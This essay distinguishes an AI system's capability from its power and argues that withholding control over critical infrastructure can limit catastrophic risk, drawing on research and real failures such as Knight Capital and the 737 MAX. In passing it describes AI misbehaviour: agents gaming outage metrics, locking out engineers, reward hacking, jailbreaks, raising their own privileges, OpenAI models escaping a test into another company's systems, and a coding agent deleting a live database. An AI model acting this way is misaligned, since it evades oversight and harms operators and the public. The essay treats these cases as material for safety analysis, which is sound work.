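# AI Capability and AI Power: Why Withholding Control over Critical Processes Matters for Catastrophic Risk

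## What the distinction is and where it comes from

An AI system's capability is what it can do, and its power is what it is in a position to change in the world. Suppose an electricity company lets its engineers ask an AI model which lines are close to their limit, or what would happen if a certain substation failed. The model may understand the grid better than anyone in the control room, but the worst it can do directly is give a bad answer, which an engineer may or may not act on. If the company then lets the same model open and close the grid's switches, its mistakes can black out a city, even though the model is no more capable than before.

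Much writing on the dangers of AI treats capability and power as the same thing, usually under the word "intelligence". Distinguishing them matters in practice because, if a catastrophe requires power as well as capability, people might prevent one by not giving AI systems control over critical processes, even where they cannot make the systems less capable or be sure what the systems will pursue.

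### Models, agents and tools

A model here is a program that gets its abilities from training on large amounts of data rather than from rules that somebody wrote out. The best known are language models, the kind behind ChatGPT. A language model takes in text and produces text, and a person or another program has to act on that text before anything else happens.

Developers enable a model to act by connecting it to software that operates tools on its behalf, such as a search engine, an email account or the control interface of a substation. The model writes a request to use a tool, the software carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model writes its next request. A model that runs in this loop towards a goal is an agent. An agent with the job of restoring power to a district might read the line sensors, request that a switch be closed, read the sensors again, find a second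 line overloaded and shift the load elsewhere. It might need an engineer's approval for every request, only for risky ones, or for none. Whoever sets up the agent chooses its tools and the rule for approvals, and can change both without changing the model.

The grid also illustrates four kinds of catastrophic risk. In an accident, the system fails without anyone intending harm. For example, the agent relies on a broken sensor and opens the wrong switch, and the fault spreads from line to line. In misuse, a person intends the harm, as when an attacker steals the agent's login and orders a blackout. In misalignment, a system pursues something other than what its developer or user intended. An agent told to minimize reported outages may stop the reports instead of preventing the outages. In loss of control, people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system whose actions cause serious harm,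 as when engineers see what the agent is doing but it has locked them out.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish accidents from misalignment. A misaligned system works as its designers built it or as its users commanded, but the design or command failed to capture what they wanted. In their small-scale example, an agent playing a boat-racing game did not malfunction, but it learned to circle one spot indefinitely, hitting the same targets for points and never heading for the finish line.

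Loss of control is more a possible result of the other failures, especially misalignment, than a fourth cause. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman distinguish it from the harm people do with AI on purpose, such as building deadlier weapons or watching a population more closely. In those cases people still control the AI, and the danger comes from how they use it.

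### From capability to loss of control

Narayanan and Kapoor also state the distinction most clearly. They think "intelligence" is too vague a word to reason with, especially when writers use it to rank species on a single scale, and that the property at stake is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They point out that people today differ very little in their biology from their distant ancestors, yet can alter the planet's climate because their knowledge and technology have grown. Modern humans are already "superintelligent" by the standards of people without technology.

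Distinguishing capability from power splits the familiar worry about AI into two steps. First, rising capabilities lead to AI systems with more and more power. Second, systems with that much power lead to a loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, which leaves two places to intervene. People can try to keep very capable systems from gaining enough power to cause a catastrophe, or they can let systems become that powerful and try to keep them from acting against human interests.

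Most people who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability across the board, think the first step can't be broken because a system that much more capable than the people controlling it would gain power whatever they intended. The subtitle of Anthony Aguirre's essay *Control Inversion*, which Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI (2025) covered, says that superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it". People who hold this view therefore focus on the second step, through alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend.

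Some in the camp are pessimistic about that step as well. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), hold that developers must align an AI before it is strong enough to kill them, and that the alignment must then hold in conditions where nobody could safely have tested it. A passage from the book's online supplement, which a commenter posted under Barak's *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), compares this to trying out a colleague called Bob as mock dictator of a town before making him the real dictator of a country. Bob's good behaviour in the town is weak evidence of how he would rule the country, because the townspeople can still throw him out. His position changes between the town and the country, even if his abilities stay the same.

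Narayanan and Kapoor take the opposite view and think the first step can be broken by fairly ordinary means. For the few jobs that need superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers already build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts while people keep control of the whole. In a later guide to the essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they add that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. They write that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

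Most of the dispute is about that strong claim. But the disagreement between the two camps is more a matter of emphasis than the diagram suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor credit alignment with making language models commercially usable and less harmful, and object only to treating it as the main defence. They wrote the guide partly to contrast their view with *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapidly approaching superintelligence published two weeks before their essay. When they wrote the guide, they were already drafting a joint statement with the scenario's authors, which appeared in November 2025.

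A third option would be to stop capability from rising. This option is missing from the two-step picture only because Narayanan and Kapoor assume that capability will rise, and someone who thinks governments could halt the rise will find the picture incomplete.

### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed an early and influential classification in *Superintelligence* (2014). He divided the ways of keeping a superintelligent machine safe into capability control, which limits what the machine can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals. Motivation selection is close to what people now call alignment. Capability control included both "boxing", which confines a machine so that it can affect the world only through a few approved channels, and "stunting", which limits its mental abilities. In the terms used here, boxing limits power and leaves capability alone,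 while stunting limits capability. Bostrom thought capability control was a stopgap at best, because the outcome would eventually depend on the machine's goals.

Boaz Barak, a professor of computer science at Harvard who also works on OpenAI's alignment team, has discussed the gap between ability and position in a series of essays, most of them on the blog Windows on Theory. In the early essay he wrote with Ben Edelman, they imagine a company that could use AI in two ways, as in the grid example. As an adviser, the AI simulates the effects of a decision and recommends one to the managers, who make the choice. It has to explain the gain in terms they can check, such as revenue or market share. As chief executive, the AI pursues a long-term strategy that has no brief justification, and the company has to follow it blindly.

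Barak and Edelman doubted that the AI chief executive would have much of an advantage, because the world is too chaotic for very deep plans to work. They also pointed out that societies do not pick their leaders for intellect. On Swedish army entrance tests, the chief executives of large firms averaged a cognitive score of 6.7 and doctors averaged 7.4, although the executives earned about three times as much. This is decent evidence that the most powerful people are not necessarily the cleverest. However, it covers a narrow range of minds, and no one knows how far it applies to a machine well outside that range.

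Barak next asked whose ability is in question. In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), he observed that a person driving a forklift can lift more than a champion strongwoman, so it makes sense to treat strength as a property of the person and the machine together. Until recently it had been hard to imagine something more intelligent than people that had no agency of its own, but language models made this easier because they might lend their intelligence to whoever uses them. In *Reflections on making the atomic bomb*, published the same year, he wrote that regulation could have only a minimal effect on AI capabilities in the long run, because what can be built will be built. Anyone who agrees has a reason to look for safety measures that apply after a capability has been built.

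By January 2025 Barak was writing about power directly. He argued in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that the damage an unaligned agent can do depends on its "relative power, not its absolute power". His example is North Korea, which has more than fifty nuclear bombs by the estimate he cites. It might have ruled the world two hundred years ago with those weapons, but today it is poor and isolated because other states are stronger. Barak concluded that humanity could survive a hostile superintelligence as long as better-behaved ones outweighed it, though he granted that a single superintelligence with no rivals would succeed if it wanted to destroy humanity. On his account, then, the access that owners give a system only partly limits its power, which also depends on the strength of everyone else.

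Two later essays concern what people should hand over to AI. In *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025), he wrote that "intelligence and obedience are independent qualities" and imagined AI systems of any level of intelligence serving as "superintelligent tools". He still wanted people to stay in the loop where the stakes are high, and to do more than rubber-stamp the machine's decisions. In *All Watched Over* (2026), he expected AI to become far more intelligent than people, but denied that people would therefore have to accept its rule, benevolent or not. He worried that the temptation to give AI more control, for economic or military advantage, would be hard to resist.

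Barak doesn't fit neatly into either camp. His job falls under the second step of the chain, and much of his writing is about keeping the first step from happening by default.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel distinguished intelligence from power in a May 2026 post on his podcast's site. He recalled telling someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel realized that he had defined intelligence as power. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract concepts, he argued, the most powerful people plainly do not have the most of it. He attributed their power mainly to authority and trust. He did not deny that an AI could seek power, but he objected to treating progress in coding or science as a sign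 of it.

### Why the question is practical now

The distinction between capability and power had fairly little practical importance while language models only chatted, because a person read the answer and decided what to do about it. Agents have changed that, and the best of them now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. A commenter on Barak's *A non-review* estimates from a graph by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that the length of the tasks AI can do roughly quadruples every year. At that rate, an agent that can do one-hour tasks this year would be able to do sixteen-hour tasks in two years.

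AI agents tend to be given more power when they are given longer tasks. A person can check every step of a ten-minute task, but checking every request during a week-long task would use up most of the time saved. The agent also needs logins and standing permissions to work through the week without asking. Narayanan and Kapoor call letting AI do larger tasks from end to end an "ever-present temptation". They say doing so makes the work harder to follow and control, but they expect the added risk to hold people back.

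Barak sounded less sure that things were under control in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026). He wrote that capabilities were still improving exponentially and that models were becoming better aligned as they improved, but not by enough to match the rising stakes of the work people gave them. Dishonesty and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing what the score was meant to measure, remained unsolved. He expected AI to keep moving into higher-stakes uses in the meantime. The graphs are sketches of his intuitions rather than measurements, but they reflect the judgement of someone whose job is alignment.

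If he is right, companies and governments will decide what to connect these systems to well before anyone can vouch for how the systems will behave. Can people keep the risk of catastrophe down by refusing AI systems control over critical infrastructure and decisions, even as the systems become more capable?

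## Definitions of capability, power, access and permission

When an electricity company refuses to let an AI model operate its switches, the refusal concerns things outside the model: a control interface, a login, and a rule about whose approval a command needs. The definitions therefore have to separate what belongs to a system from what belongs to its situation, which is harder than the grid example suggests.

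### What a system can do and what it tends to do

Many of these definitions come from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Its *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) defines a system's capabilities as what it can do under ideal conditions, when someone has fully drawn out its abilities and it has the resources it needs. It defines propensities as what the system tends to do in real use. An earlier Apollo paper, *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues), gives an example of the difference. The language model GPT-3.5 usually politely refused requests for harmful content, but users who found the right wording (a "jailbreak") got the content anyway. The model already had the capability to produce it, but its propensity was to refuse.

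Capability and propensity are both hard to test. A model that fails a capability test may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to draw it out, so the test gives only a lower bound on what the model can do. A propensity test can mislead because a system that behaves well in the test may behave differently once its tools and the stakes change.

The word "can" is also ambiguous. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) borrows a distinction from the philosophy of action between generic and specific capabilities. "Jian can hit a home run" is a generic claim, and it may be true while Jian is asleep. "Jian can hit a home run on the next pitch" is a specific claim, and it is false unless Jian is standing there with a bat. People who say that a model can pass the bar exam are making a generic claim, while those who worry about what an agent can do to the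 power grid tonight are concerned with a specific capability.

Sharkey and colleagues have a finer version for AI, built on the idea of an affordance, which is a resource or opportunity for affecting the world that is available to a system, such as internet access or a control interface. They distinguish:

- **Absolute capabilities**, the things a system could do given any affordances at all. A chatbot that sits unloaded in cold storage still has the absolute capability to chat.
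- **Contextual capabilities**, the things it could do right now with the affordances it has. A system without an internet connection has no contextual capability to browse the web, however good it would be at browsing.
- **Reachable capabilities**, which add whatever it could do with affordances it could get for itself from where it is. GPT-4 might fail to add two six-digit numbers, but if it can browse the web it can find a calculator.

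Giving an AI system more affordances increases its contextual and reachable capabilities but doesn't change its absolute capabilities. Training can do the reverse. While a language model learns from a fixed body of text, its absolute capabilities may grow enormously, but all it can do during that training is predict the text.

"Capability" on its own here means absolute capability, because that is the part that stays with a system when somebody moves it. Taken literally, though, the definition is too broad. A kitchen timer would be absolutely capable of launching a missile, because somebody could wire its bell to a launcher. It is more sensible to attribute only the timekeeping to the timer and the rest to the launcher, but that requires a way to separate the two contributions.

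A system's capabilities also depend on what counts as part of the system. Sharkey and colleagues include the standing instructions that developers place ahead of a user's request, along with any database the model consults. A model with no skill at hacking may show some once those instructions include the documentation for hacking software. If the same documentation is on a website instead, it is an affordance that the system needs an internet connection to use. Either boundary is defensible. But a company that cuts off internet access and then puts the documentation in the instructions may overestimate how much it has limited the system.

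### Power to, power over, and authority

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment, which makes power look like one more capability, since changing things is something a system can do. They also blur the two in a caption in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which attributes human power to the technology people use "to increase our capabilities". Their distinction holds only if capability means the abilities a system keeps in any setting, and power means what it can bring about in its current situation. Power in this sense depends on the system's situation as well as its abilities, so capability is one component of power.

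The political philosopher Peter Morriss distinguished ability from ableness, a distinction that the political scientist Keith Dowding considers important for measuring what people can do. A strong swimmer in a prison cell has the ability to swim but not the ableness, because there is no water. Morriss also warned against the vehicle fallacy, the mistake of reducing power to the resources it depends on. Dowding thinks that whether this is a fallacy depends on how one measures the resources. The warning still seems useful for AI. An auditor can learn something about an agent's power by counting its logins, but a skilled engineer can do more with the same login than a passer-by can.

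Beyond this there is little agreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power*, many theorists regard power as an "essentially contested" concept, a view associated with Steven Lukes, though others, including Morriss, disagree. One long-running dispute is over whether to understand power as power *to* do something or power *over* someone. Max Weber's classic definition takes the second approach, defining power as the chance that one person in a social relationship can get their way even if others resist. According to a passage quoted in Social Theory Applied's *Social theory and the problem of power* (2013), power over others always relates one party to another, while power to accomplish something may involve nobody else.

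An AI agent can have power to do something or power over people. If it can close a switch that restores a street's electricity, it has power to restore it. If repair crews go wherever it sends them, it has power over the crews. Its power to restore electricity depends on wiring, while its power over the crews depends on their cooperation, which they can withdraw.

Authority, the recognised right to decide or act, is a common source of power over others because people and machines carry out what is decided. A judge who sends someone to prison does none of the physical work. Clerks, drivers and guards do it because they accept that the decision was the judge's to make. Machines check authority more crudely. A substation switch opens on a command from any account on its list, whoever or whatever is using it.

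### A formula for power

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives a numerical measure of the power to do things. The paper is best known for its theorems that optimal agents tend to seek power, but the measure is useful without them. It is based on a philosophical view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. On this view, money is power because it helps with most goals, and a person under physical restraint has little power because most goals are harder to achieve.

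The setting is a simplified world with a finite number of states. The agent acts, the world moves to another state, and a reward function assigns each state a number for how good it is according to some goal. The power that a state gives the agent is

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current state. R is a reward function, which stands for one possible goal, and R(s) is the reward for being in the current state. V\*(s) is the total reward the agent would collect from now on if it pursued that goal as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. The discount rate γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. A reward one step away is multiplied by γ, a reward two steps away by γ², and so on. E is an average over possible goals, drawn from a distribution the analyst chooses.

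Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is. The remaining rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ makes the weights add up to 1, so POWER is an average reward per step rather than a total that grows as γ approaches 1.

Suppose an agent is about to choose one of n end states and stay there forever. The rewards of the end states are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9 and the best end state has a reward of 0.8, the agent's discounted future rewards add up to 0.8 × 9, or 7.2. Multiplying by (1 − 0.9)/0.9, or 1/9, gives 0.8 again, so POWER in this example is the average reward of the best end state. The chance that all n rewards fall below some number x between 0 and 1 is xⁿ, so the average highest reward is n/(n + 1), which is 0.5 for one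 end state, 0.75 for three and 0.9 for nine.

An agent with one end state has no choice, so the 0.5 is what it gets by luck on average. It does not mean that the agent is half as powerful as it could be. An agent's excess over 0.5 is what it gains from having a choice.

An agent that picks at random gets 0.5 however many end states there are, because a random pick has an average reward. An agent that knows how to reach only three of the nine gets 0.75. Options are worth something only to an agent that can tell them apart and get to them:

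| Agent | 1 end state | 3 end states | 9 end states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the best | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Can reach at most three | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Picks at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

This also suggests a way to deal with the kitchen timer. Comparing a system with a random chooser that has the same equipment separates the system's contribution from the equipment's.

In an appendix on limited agents, Turner and colleagues note that some choice of lottery ticket would win, yet it seems wrong to say that their reader has the power to win the lottery. They then describe a junction. Going left leads to a choice of two end states, both easy to find. Going right leads to a choice of three, but two of them can each be reached only by one particular action, and the number of possible actions has ten billion zeros. With the same uniform rewards and agents that care only about the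 long run, an agent that knows everything scores 0.67 on the left and 0.75 on the right, so the right is the more powerful position. The left is more powerful for an agent that has never found the two hidden actions, because it still scores 0.67 there but only 0.5 on the right.

I think this is the paper's most useful point about withholding control, because it shows that an agent's power can grow even if its access stays the same. If a company replaces the model behind the agent with a better one, the agent may be able to do more with the same tools and logins.

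POWER doesn't measure what is at stake for anyone else. By the same arithmetic, an agent that chooses among nine report templates scores 0.9, while an agent that chooses whether to black out a city scores 0.67. POWER also doesn't capture the risk of accidents, because it measures how well an agent can achieve its goals, and an agent can cause an accident without having any. An agent that chooses at random whether to black out the city scores only 0.5 but may still cause a blackout. Narayanan and Kapoor's looser definition handles accidents better because it includes changing the environment by mistake.

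The formula leaves out other agents, so it cannot express Barak's point that the danger depends on relative strength. Turner and colleagues say they do not yet formally understand when an agent that seeks POWER takes power away from others. The formula also counts every physically possible action, whether or not anyone has authorised it.

### Context, affordances and permissions

Granted power is power that people deliberately give a system through access, permission or authority. Acquired power is power that a system obtains without anyone deciding to give it. Deployers directly control only granted power, which Stix and colleagues divide into parts that deployers can check one by one.

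They turned to these outside factors because researchers had not agreed on which capabilities and propensities could lead to a loss of control, how much of each it would take, or how several might combine. Even the companies' warning thresholds for AI that does AI research were based on different things. Anthropic's was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, while Google DeepMind's was a substantial acceleration of AI progress. A power company has to decide who gets a login before these disagreements are resolved.

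The first part of the scheme is the deployment context, meaning where a system works and what it does there. Stix and colleagues compare two systems in the same military, one that scans and transliterates archive documents and one that helps select targets. A fault may be equally likely in both, but it is likely to be disastrous only in targeting. They call a context high-stakes if a malfunction could do severe damage and is likely to cascade because of complexity and lack of time. The similar term "critical process" means a physical, digital or institutional process whose failure could cause severe, fast-spreading or irreversible harm.

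One affordance can lead to others. An agent that can send email can contact anyone with an address. An agent that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials may be able to give itself more computing resources or raise its own privileges. Stix and colleagues therefore advise asking whether the task needs the affordance, then considering every action it would make possible, including those nobody intends.

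A permission is an authorisation to use a capability through an available affordance. An agent may have a connection to a social media site and permission to read posts but not to publish them. It may also have permission to publish but no connection to the site, so it cannot use the permission until someone connects it. In everyday speech, "access" usually covers both the connection and the permission, which is one reason arguments about it become confused. A written rule against publishing is a much weaker barrier than an account that cannot publish.

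For permissions, the playbook relies on least privilege, the security principle that an actor gets only the access its task requires. Withholding control is narrower and means not letting an AI system take actions or make decisions in a critical process unless people keep effective authority over the outcome. For example, an agent with wider access to a company's holiday calendar than it needs violates least privilege but doesn't control anything critical.

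### Autonomy as a design choice

Autonomy is the degree to which a system acts without a person deciding or approving each step. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. To show this, they change only the user's role and keep the agent's model, tools and computer the same. In each case, the user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

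| Level | User's role | How the work gets done |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests searches or summarises on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | They share the plan and the work, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice, and the user can request changes but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only for passwords, help with obstacles, and approval of consequential actions |
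| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can read the log or press an emergency off-switch |

Scales like this predate language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea vehicles. Feng and colleagues add that a higher level isn't an achievement. A very capable agent can operate at level 1, and a weak one can operate at level 5 on a simple task.

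They also distinguish autonomy from what they call agency, which depends largely on an agent's tools and so is similar to affordances. An agent whose only tool is a calculator might run all day without supervision, which would give it a lot of autonomy but hardly any power. Another agent might have dozens of tools but stop to ask before using them.

Autonomy is harder to measure separately from capability than to define separately. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) finds that most evaluations of autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks. Feng and colleagues propose a test in which an agent first attempts a task alone, and a user then gives it more and more help until it succeeds. The least help it needs determines its autonomy level. But this comes closer to measuring how much help the agent needs, which is a matter of capability, than how often its developers require it to check with the user.

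A lower autonomy level does not always mean less risk. Feng and colleagues compare two agents that might earn money on their own, one at level 5 and one at level 4 that needs a user's approval. If the user simply clicks "approve", the risks are about the same.

### One agent under four arrangements

Suppose the electricity company wants an agent to help restore power to a district after a storm. The model stays the same throughout.

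With read-only access, the agent can see the line sensors and switch positions and map likely faults, but it cannot move a switch. That removes the most direct route to harm. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that other routes remain if the agent's output influences people or feeds systems with broader permissions. If the company's scheduling software reads the map and sends out crews automatically, the agent is in effect dispatching crews, although it has permission only to read.

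Next, the company lets the AI recommend actions, such as closing a particular switch, but an engineer still has to close it. A mistake at this stage results in bad advice, which the engineer can catch if they have time and another source of information about the line.

Under the third arrangement, the agent has the control interface, but the software holds every command until an engineer approves it. The agent therefore has the affordance but only conditional permission to use it. The protection this gives the district depends on how carefully the engineer reviews each command. An engineer who receives 200 requests an hour has 18 seconds for each, and Feng and colleagues list rubber-stamping among the unsolved problems of level 4.

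Finally, the agent has standing permission to operate the switches without approval, while an engineer watches the log. A wrong command takes effect before anyone has read it. The company can still limit the damage by giving the agent access only to switches that each serve a few dozen homes. It might reasonably prefer that to an agent that needs approval but can switch off the whole district, since a tired engineer could approve a wrong command.

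ExxonMobil rates an AI agent's capability and its allowed autonomy on separate five-point scales, as *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes. One of the company's systems finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It can plan and finish the whole job (capability level 4), but the company lets it act only under supervision (autonomy level 3) because an unsupervised repair could corrupt downstream data. The company could further restrict it to giving advice without reassessing its capability.

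A second system answers engineers' questions about oil and gas wells, using about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision, but it only advises. No independent record exists to check its answers against, and nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is down the well. Zheng and colleagues report no failure rates for either system, so the cases are evidence that a company can restrict agents to less than they are able to do, but they do not show how much harm this prevents.

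Sienicki and Sienicki summarize this as "capability + autonomy + access", which together give a system the potential for consequential action in the world. They warn that the plus signs mean a combination, not a sum. The random chooser shows why a sum would be wrong, since extra options add nothing to its score. They also don't treat all three as requirements for catastrophe. A person who intends harm can supply the autonomy that a system lacks, and a system that only produces text can have influence through the people who rely on it.

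### An adviser everyone obeys, and many copies of one model

If the company stops at the second arrangement, the agent recommends and the engineers decide. But if the engineers never overrule the agent in two years, it may in practice be running the grid, even though it has no formal authority or permission to act.

By the definitions above, the agent has power over the engineers if they would follow it even when it was wrong. This would count as acquired power because nobody decided to hand over the decisions, even if the agent did not seek it. Weber's definition is hard to apply here because it concerns getting one's way against resistance, and nobody is resisting. Lukes's broader view allows for power without open conflict.

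But the record of agreement doesn't settle the matter, because the engineers may have checked every recommendation and found it sound. Testers can find out by slipping some bad recommendations into an exercise and seeing whether the engineers refuse them. This is why the definition of withholding control includes the word *effective* before "authority". The engineers have effective authority if they can spot a bad recommendation, are free to refuse it, and can enforce the refusal. Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar distinction for whole societies, where formal authority could persist after people had lost real influence. They add that people can have real influence without supervising every action, as long as they can still challenge decisions and change the arrangements.

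In the other hard case, copies of a model hold many small permissions. Suppose half a million households each let a copy of the same model run a two-kilowatt heater. Each grant satisfies least privilege, and no household has handed over control of anything critical. Together, the copies control a gigawatt of demand, about the output of a large power station, and switching it all on or off at once could destabilise the grid.

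Whether that is one system with a lot of power or half a million with very little depends on what could make the copies act together. Zheng and colleagues assess the capability of a group of agents as a whole, because agents that can each handle a single task may jointly carry out a larger plan. It makes sense to assess power the same way, but with some care. Sienicki and Sienicki note that copies may coordinate poorly, so their number is a poor guide to what they could achieve on purpose. But copies can cause an accident without coordinating. If they all misread the same price signal in the same way, all the heaters switch at once. An assessment of accident risk should therefore treat everything that would fail together as one unit, even if each household gave permission for only one heater.

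## Weak systems with much control and strong systems with little

The grid agent and the half-million heaters are hypothetical, but some real systems have had far more power than ability, or the reverse. The table sorts a few of them. "Much power" here means that a system could do serious damage before anyone stopped it, which is a much lower threshold than catastrophe.

| | Little power | Much power |
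|---|---|---|
| Little capability | The boat-racing agent that circled for points | Knight Capital's order router (2012); the MCAS function of the Boeing 737 MAX (2018 and 2019); more doubtfully, a coding agent that deleted a live database (2026) |
| Great capability | Claude, while proving the Riemann hypothesis (2026) | OpenAI models that broke out of a test and into another company's systems (2026) |

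The OpenAI models used access that nobody had granted them, while the other systems in the table had only the power that people gave them. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes the OpenAI incident and similar ones that summer.

### Knight Capital's order router

Knight Capital was a stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Its program SMARS split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. SMARS followed fixed rules and had little or no intelligence. But it was connected directly to the market and was allowed to send orders without anyone's approval.

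*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the American markets regulator, the SEC, sets out what went wrong. In 2003 Knight stopped using a feature of the router called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Power Peg used a counter to stop once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 it wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work.

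When the market opened on 1 August, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and so kept buying and selling shares for orders that were already complete. From 212 small customer orders, Knight made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Knight lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions. In 37 stocks, its trades made up over half the volume while the price moved by more than 10%, so other investors also got the wrong prices.

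Knight's staff could have disconnected the router at any time, even before they found the bug. They had some warning, since an internal system sent 97 emails mentioning Power Peg before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed these as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Senior staff saw a large position building up at the open, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the bug while the router kept trading. The bug was hard to find, and at one point they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which made those servers run Power Peg as well.

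An automatic limit would have helped most. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it did not stop the orders. The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic limit would have stopped the orders almost immediately. It might sometimes have interrupted legitimate trading, because the account held other positions too. But Knight already used automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

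The SEC also pointed out that a second technician could have caught the missed server. That would have been cheaper, but it guards against only one kind of mistake, whereas a limit on positions works whatever the cause. The previous October, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk used test data for live quotes, and responded by fixing that particular problem. When the SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement with Knight, the charge was that the firm had market access without adequate safeguards, not that it had a bug.

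### The flight-control software of the 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, which made the plane unstable in some rare flight conditions. Albright (2019), a pilot, explains that Boeing dealt with this through software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to avoid certifying a new type of aircraft or requiring more pilot training. MCAS read the angle at which the air met the wing from a single sensor. If the angle was too steep, it tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without a pilot's approval.

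Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development without making it more intelligent. It raised the amount MCAS could move the stabilizer from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, according to a Seattle Times article on the Indonesian investigation that a user copied into the pilots' forum thread *MAX’s Return Delayed by FAA Reevaluation of 737 Safety Procedures*. Yet Bellamy (2019) reports that Boeing rated the hazard of a failure only as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". The total movement could exceed 2.5 degrees, because MCAS could reset and push the nose down again.

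On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta with a wrongly adjusted sensor. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the plane hit the sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people aboard, according to AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*. On 10 March 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 began giving false readings ten seconds after the nose lifted off the runway. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* describes how the engines stayed at takeoff thrust and the crew struggled increasingly to counter MCAS until they no longer could. The flight lasted six minutes, and 157 people died.

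The pilots could override MCAS. They could raise the nose again with an electric switch, but MCAS could then start over. They could also stop it completely with two cutout switches, as the crew of the flight just before the Lion Air crash had done in the same aircraft. The NTSB, the American accident investigator, reports that the captain noticed the pattern after it had repeated several times and used the switches. When he turned the system back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he cut it out again.

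So a crew could stop MCAS within seconds once they understood what was happening. Boeing had made that difficult by leaving MCAS out of the aircraft manuals and pilot training, according to the Indonesian findings that The Independent quotes. Boeing's hazard assessment also relied on assumptions about how quickly pilots would recognise the fault and respond, and the NTSB found that the accident crews, who were dealing with several alarms at once, had not behaved that way. The cutout switches also disabled the pilots' own electric control of the stabilizer, leaving them with a hand-turned wheel.

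The American aviation regulator's summary of the changes it required before the plane could fly again lists the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues (FAA, 2022). Requiring two sensors to agree restricts when MCAS can act, and preventing repeated commands limits how far it can move the stabilizer in total. The total limit seems more important because it still protects the plane if both sensors are wrong, as long as the pilots can overcome the movement it allows.

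MCAS was one of several things that went wrong. The KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, named no single cause in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), and its 89 findings included faults in maintenance and pilot reporting. According to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, Ethiopia's investigators called MCAS the most probable cause of the second crash, but the NTSB contested their report.

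### A coding agent and two and a half years of coursework

Alexey Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* describes how he lost the live database of an online course platform on 26 February 2026. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a different website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The agent used Terraform, a tool that builds and deletes cloud servers and databases. Terraform records what it has built in a state file, and its "destroy" command deletes everything listed in that file.

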